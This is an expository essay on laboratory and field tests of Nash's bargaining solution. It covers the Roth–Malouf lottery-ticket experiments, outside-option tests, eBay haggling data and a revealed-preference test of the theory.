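In one experiment, ten pairs of players bargained over how to divide a dollar. All ten split it equally, as efficiency and symmetry require. Another ten pairs divided a dollar when one player could receive at most 60 cents, like a seller whose buyer has limited cash. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the restricted player would get only 37.5 cents, but all ten pairs again split the dollar equally, in line with independence of irrelevant alternatives.

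The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other. If utility is proportional to money, doubling the value of one player's chips only changes the units of that player's utility, so under the scale axiom the players should take 30 chips each and earn 60 and 30 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so both earned 40 cents.

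Ordinary caution does not explain this result. If each player's utility is the square root of the money gained and the first player takes $x$ chips, the Nash product is

$$\sqrt{2x}\,\sqrt{60 - x},$$

which is still largest at $x = 30$. But somebody determined to defend Nash could choose other utilities. If neither player cared about money beyond 40 cents, for example, the division they chose would have the largest Nash product.

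Those utilities are far-fetched, but the general objection was serious. According to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, game theorists were not persuaded by experiments that assumed everyone had the same utility for money, because Nash's theory attributes all differences between bargainers to their utilities.

### Paying people in lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf met this objection in an experiment published in 1979, which they describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Their players bargained over lottery tickets instead of money. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning their own cash prize and otherwise won nothing. If we set the player's utility at 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing, 40% of the tickets has a utility of 0.4, however cautious the player is. The feasible set is then a symmetric triangle whatever the two prizes are worth,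 and Nash's solution gives each player half of the tickets.

The players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged messages without knowing who their opponents were. In some games both could win $1, and in others one could win $3.75 and the other $1.25. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and they divided the lottery tickets almost equally in every game. In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes. When the prizes in these pairs were unequal, the player with the smaller one received about 67% of the tickets on average, close to the 75% that would have given both the same expected winnings.

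Roth and Malouf then ran 184 more games with chips worth a fixed amount of money, and found the same pattern.

| What the players divided | Nash solution | Equal money | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 chips worth 2 and 1 cents, both values known | 30 and 30 | 20 and 40 | 20 and 40 in all ten pairs |
| Tickets for prizes of $3.75 and $1.25, both prizes known | 50% and 50% | 25% and 75% | About 33% and 67% on average |
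| The same tickets, only own prize known | 50% and 50% | 25% and 75% | About 51% and 49% on average |
| 100 chips worth 3 and 1 cents, both values known | 50 and 50 | 25 and 75 | About 32 and 68 on average |

In Nash's theory, knowing the other player's prize should not matter in the ticket games, because each player's utility is that player's percentage of the tickets, which both can see. Both versions of the experiment therefore met Nash's condition of full information. However, lottery tickets only remove the effect of attitudes to risk, so a player may still care about what the other one earns.

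The chip games also produced a violation that comparisons of money cannot explain. In some of them, each chip the second player gave up allowed the first to have two more, so the first could get as many as 150 chips and the second 75. If utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution gives them 75 and 37.5 chips. When each player knew only the value of their own chips, pairs usually took 50 each, apparently because the number of chips was the only thing both could see.

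People did not insist on equality when it helped neither player, though. In another game, one player could get at most 60% of the tickets and the other at most 30%, and neither limit depended on the other's share. The strict equal-gains rule would give each player 30% and waste the rest. Only one of 19 pairs chose that split, while 17 agreed on 60% and 30%, as Nash's rule also predicts.

### Whose knowledge matters

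In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) examined which player's knowledge of the other's prize affected the agreements. One player could win $20 and the other $5. In different versions of the game, neither player knew the other's prize, only one did, or both did. In half of the games, who knew the other's prize was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on.

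The terms depended on what the $5 player knew. If that player did not know about the $20 prize, agreements clustered at an equal split of the tickets, even when the $20 player knew both prizes. If the $5 player did know, there was a second cluster at 80% of the tickets for the $5 player and 20% for the $20 player, which made their expected winnings equal.

Information also affected how often the players failed to agree, as the figures in *Nash Bargaining* show.

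| Who knew both prizes | Talks that failed, with common knowledge | Talks that failed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The failure rate was highest when the $5 player knew both prizes but did not know whether the $20 player did. Roth explains that the $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was so small, and the $5 player could not tell honest doubt from a bluff. Without common knowledge, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but reached agreement less often, and the two effects cancelled out. Roth therefore thinks that the players understood this trade-off, even though Nash's theory does not predict their behaviour.

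Talks broke down 17% of the time even when both players knew both prizes and this was common knowledge, so private information cannot explain every breakdown. Nash's efficiency axiom implies that these talks should never have broken down.

### Outside options in the laboratory

The outside-option principle has done better in experiments than the scale axiom. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the principle with the usual method, which treats an outside option as a disagreement payoff. Experimenters call the usual method's prediction "split the difference", because each party gets its option plus half of what remains. They call the outside-option principle's prediction "deal me out", because an option has no effect unless it is worth more than an equal share.

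For the seller with a standing offer of 6 in the 4-and-10 example, the conventional prediction is a price of 8, and the deal-me-out prediction is 7. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found that deal-me-out performed well compared with the conventional prediction.

This is good evidence against using every alternative as a disagreement payoff, but weaker evidence that people reason as Rubinstein's model assumes. Someone who always proposes an equal split, and offers more only when the other party would otherwise leave, would make the same deals.

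Changing who can leave the negotiation, and when, gives a sharper test of the strategic theory. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared a "bazaar", where only the party who has just received an offer can leave, with a "high-tech market", where the proposer can also leave after a refusal. The theory predicts that the first proposer will get much more in the high-tech market, because they can present their offer as final. Sloof's results confirmed the predictions only after he allowed for people who dislike unequal outcomes.

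### When people can learn

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to learn which demands earned the most. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993), 16 groups of 12 people could learn this by playing Nash's demand game repeatedly with changing partners, half the time in each role. They earned lottery tickets for a $10 prize. As in Nash's own version of the game, the probability that two demands were feasible fell gradually near the edge of the feasible set.

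The feasible set was lopsided, so that different rules gave clearly different answers:

| Rule | Tickets for player 1 | Tickets for player 2 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 | 16.81 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 23.12 |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 24.36 |
| Largest total | 9.9 | 2.1 | 20.79 |

Each group first played ten practice games against a computer that steered it towards one of these four outcomes, and its members then played 40 games with one another. Groups that started near equal gains or the largest total moved away from those outcomes. By the end, the typical player's demand was nearly the best possible against the others, often to within a fraction of a penny.

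This is the most favourable evidence for Nash's strategic argument, but it does not single out his solution. The computer only allowed demands in steps of a tenth of a ticket, which created several equilibria, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. The players also had a graphic display that helped them find their best demand. In one version, Binmore and colleagues removed the information about expected winnings, and the players behaved much as before.

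After the games, the players said what demand they thought was fair. Their answers closely matched what their own group had ended up doing. People's sense of fairness may therefore come partly from how they have bargained in the past, as well as affecting how they bargain now.

### Free-form bargaining

Nash's solution also predicts how far the terms move when one side's disagreement payoff changes. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this with subjects who knew the surplus and both disagreement payoffs. The terms moved only about half as much as predicted. In the 4-and-10 example, raising the seller's disagreement payoff by 2 should raise the price by 1, but a pair who behaved like these subjects would raise it by only about 0.50.

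The response was similarly weak in Nash's demand game and in free-form talks, and in early and late rounds. Moderately higher stakes made no difference. Anbarci and Feltovich prove that standard expected utility theory cannot explain the result, even if people are cautious. A simple model in which people also care about the other party's payoff can explain it.

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested the axioms more broadly, with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. They could chat, make any offer and quit whenever they liked. Both could see how much each of them would earn from any division. Navarro and Veszteg used twelve situations, varying how many eggs each person's hens laid, how heavily large earnings were taxed, and how many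 hens each person would keep without a deal.

About 86% of the pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens. In the one symmetric situation, 94 of 105 pairs divided the hens equally. Taxes that applied only to outcomes better than the one people would have chosen without the tax generally had no significant effect. This supports independence of irrelevant alternatives.

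The scale axiom failed again. In one situation, each person would keep 30 hens without a deal, but one person's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's. Nash's rule gives each person 75 hens. The most common agreement gave 100 hens to the person whose hens laid fewer eggs and 50 to the other, so that their earnings were equal.

People violate the scale axiom most consistently, although critics since the 1950s have concentrated on independence of irrelevant alternatives. People do respect independence, but this is only weak support for the Nash solution, because people who always divide money equally will also ignore the removal of other options, as long as an equal division is still possible.

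Some people accepted less than they would have earned without an agreement. In two situations, one person would have earned 180 without an agreement and the other 30, but about 19% of the agreements gave them 100 each. When an equal split meant the better-off person would lose 17% of what they would have earned without an agreement, 32% of the agreements were equal, but nobody agreed to an equal split when the loss was 62%.

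Navarro and Veszteg compared several rules by how often each predicted the exact agreement and by how far, on average, its predictions were from the actual agreements.

| Rule | Agreements predicted exactly | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division of money | 45.5% | 20.55 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.73 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.29 |
| Equal gains over the disagreement payoffs | 24.4% | 15.17 |
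| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.29 |

Equal division often predicted the outcome exactly, but its errors were large. Deal-me-out was exactly right nearly as often, and its predictions were usually closer to the outcome. The main results were the same in 2018, when another 84 people bargained over tokens with different exchange rates and no mention of hens, farms or taxes.

The success of deal-me-out suggests a partial defence of the strategic theory. People could quit at any time, so the hens they would keep if they quit may have worked more like an outside option than a disagreement payoff. Those hens would then have mattered only when they were worth more than the proposed deal, which could explain why they affected the terms so little. This defence does not explain why people gave fewer hens to the person whose hens laid more eggs, or why some accepted less than they could have had by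 quitting.

### Haggling on eBay

Buyers and sellers in real markets generally can't see what both sides will earn from a deal, whereas students dividing a sum in a laboratory usually can. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied how such buyers and sellers haggle over listed prices on eBay's Best Offer platform. Their data cover over 88 million listings, including more than 25 million with back-and-forth bargaining.

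About a third of the bargaining interactions ended in immediate agreement, according to the later version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. Most of the rest ended in disagreement or delayed agreement. Only immediate agreement fits Rubinstein's model with known preferences, but models with private information can explain the other outcomes.

Failed talks alone do not refute Nash's efficiency axiom, since some of the buyers may have valued the good less than the seller did. But Freyberger and Larsen estimate that many failed talks on eBay had a surplus to divide. Immediate agreement does not prove that the parties reached the Nash price either, because the records contain offers and prices but not reservation prices.

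Backus and colleagues found that traders in a stronger bargaining position typically did better, as bargaining theory predicts, and that traders often offered to split the difference between the two sides' offers. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) likewise found that people favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones in seven settings, including used cars, rickshaw rides, housing, insurance claims and international tariff talks.

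Splitting the difference gives a price halfway between two offers, while the Nash price for parties who care only about average money is halfway between their reservation prices. The two midpoints are the same only if both parties have exaggerated by the same amount. If the Nash price is 7 but the seller has asked for 9 and the buyer has offered 6, the midpoint of the offers is 7.50. Had the seller asked for 9.80, it would have been 7.90.

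Splitting the difference resembles what Roth and Malouf's players did when they did not know what each other's chips were worth. The offers are often the only numbers that both the buyer and the seller can see, so the midpoint between them is the easiest equal split to propose. Keniston and colleagues show that strategic traders with private information could also split the difference in equilibrium, so the pattern does not prove that people care about fairness.

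The eBay records also cast doubt on Nash's assumption that bargainers are equally skilled. In *An Empirical Analysis of Stubborn Bargaining*, Send and Serena (2021) used them to show that sellers who had asked for the same price more than once were more likely to do so again. Some of what Böhm-Bawerk called "obstinacy" may therefore be a lasting trait.

### What deals can refute without known utilities

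An observer who does not know the parties' utilities can test whether any utilities would make their deals consistent with Nash's solution. Economists call this a revealed-preference test because it relies on what people choose rather than on assumptions about what they want.

Suppose we watch the same seller and buyer divide surpluses of different sizes, and neither would gain anything without a deal. We assume only that each cares about its own money, prefers more of it and does not like gambling, and that these preferences stay the same. If the seller gains $x$ and the buyer gains $y$, Nash's rule requires

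$$\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} = \frac{v'(y)}{v(y)}.$$

The left side falls as the seller's gain rises, and the right side falls as the buyer's gain rises. So if the seller gains more in one deal than in another, the buyer must gain more too. If the pair split a surplus of 6 into 3 each, and a surplus of 10 into 8 for the seller and 2 for the buyer, there are no utilities of this kind for which both splits follow Nash's rule.

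This test cannot reject anything else. Take any list of deals in which both gains rise together. To fit them, we need a number $z$ for each deal that equals both $u(x)/u'(x)$ and $v(y)/v'(y)$. For someone who does not like gambling, this ratio starts at zero and rises at least as fast as the gain, because

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(\frac{u}{u'}\right) = 1 - \frac{u\,u''}{(u')^2} \geq 1.$$

We can always choose values of $z$ that rise fast enough for both parties. Suppose they split 6 into 5 and 1, and 10 into 6 and 4. Setting $z = 5$ for the first deal and $z = 8$ for the second works, so some pair of utilities makes both deals Nash solutions. Such utilities also exist for a buyer and seller who always split the money equally, and for a buyer and seller where the seller always takes 90%.

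Changes in the disagreement payoffs make the test more demanding. If the seller would receive $d$ without a deal, the left side of the condition becomes $u'(x)/(u(x) - u(d))$, where $x$ is now everything the seller receives. This expression increases with $d$, so the seller must receive more if their disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. A pair who always split the money equally, regardless of their disagreement payoffs, would fail this test, and so would a person who accepted 100 instead of 180.

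When people bargain over lottery tickets, experimenters can predict the outcome exactly, because they know the utilities of anyone who cares only about their own prize. Each of these tests still depends on that condition. If a person's utility can also depend on the other party's money, or can change from one deal to the next, the same deals no longer refute the theory.

### Can social norms rescue the theory?

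A defender of Nash can reply that the experimenters used the wrong utilities. Perhaps people do maximize the Nash product, but their utilities include a dislike of earning less than the other party. The idea is reasonable, and Sloof, like Anbarci and Feltovich in their study, needed something similar to explain the results.

If both players wanted equal winnings, a player with a $20 prize who alone knew both prizes should have been willing to give the player with a $5 prize more than half of the lottery tickets. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, agreements in that case still clustered at an equal split of the tickets. The results fit better if people object to earning less than others but care much less about earning more than them.

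Another defence is that norms work by coordinating expectations. Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people expect one another to expect, and the survey *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes his view that most situations offer some clue to such an outcome. An equal division of money or tickets is an obvious candidate. Roth reports two experiments that support this explanation. In one, from 1981, he, Malouf and Keith Murnighan expressed the prizes in an artificial commodity instead of money. The strategic position was the same, but information about the other player's prize no longer had the same effect, so the effect seems to have a social element.

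In a 1983 experiment, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker led players to expect different splits of lottery tickets. One player in each game could win $40 and the other $10. For the first 15 of 25 games, players unknowingly faced a computer that accustomed some to an equal split and others to 20% for the $40 player and 80% for the $10 player. They then played one another and could see how their opponents had recently done. Roth takes the results as support for the view that knowing the prizes changes which demands people find credible.

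In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni (2019) studied people who had to coordinate without talking and found that focal points based on cues unrelated to payoffs helped them much less when their interests conflicted. Players who knew their own payoffs could not ignore them, even though this information did not help them coordinate.

Explaining the outcome by bargainers' expectations would substantially change Nash's theory. Nash claimed that the feasible set and the disagreement point determine the agreement, but on the focal-point account, two pairs of bargainers with the same utilities can settle on different prices because they have different histories. Maximizing the Nash product then describes the outcome only if experience pushes people towards it, as it partly did in Binmore's demand games.

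The model could also represent a norm as a bargaining weight, but it is then testable only if the weight stays the same across negotiations. Navarro and Veszteg looked for lasting differences between people by following each person through all their negotiations. Very few had a personal advantage or disadvantage of more than 10 of the 150 hens.

Nash's theory therefore remains testable if its defenders specify the norm before they see the deals. For example, they could use one set of negotiations to estimate how much people dislike earning less, then predict prices in another with different reservation prices or disagreement payoffs. Such a model would have to predict prices better than deal-me-out, which came closer to the agreements in Paris and Tokyo without any weights or estimated utilities.
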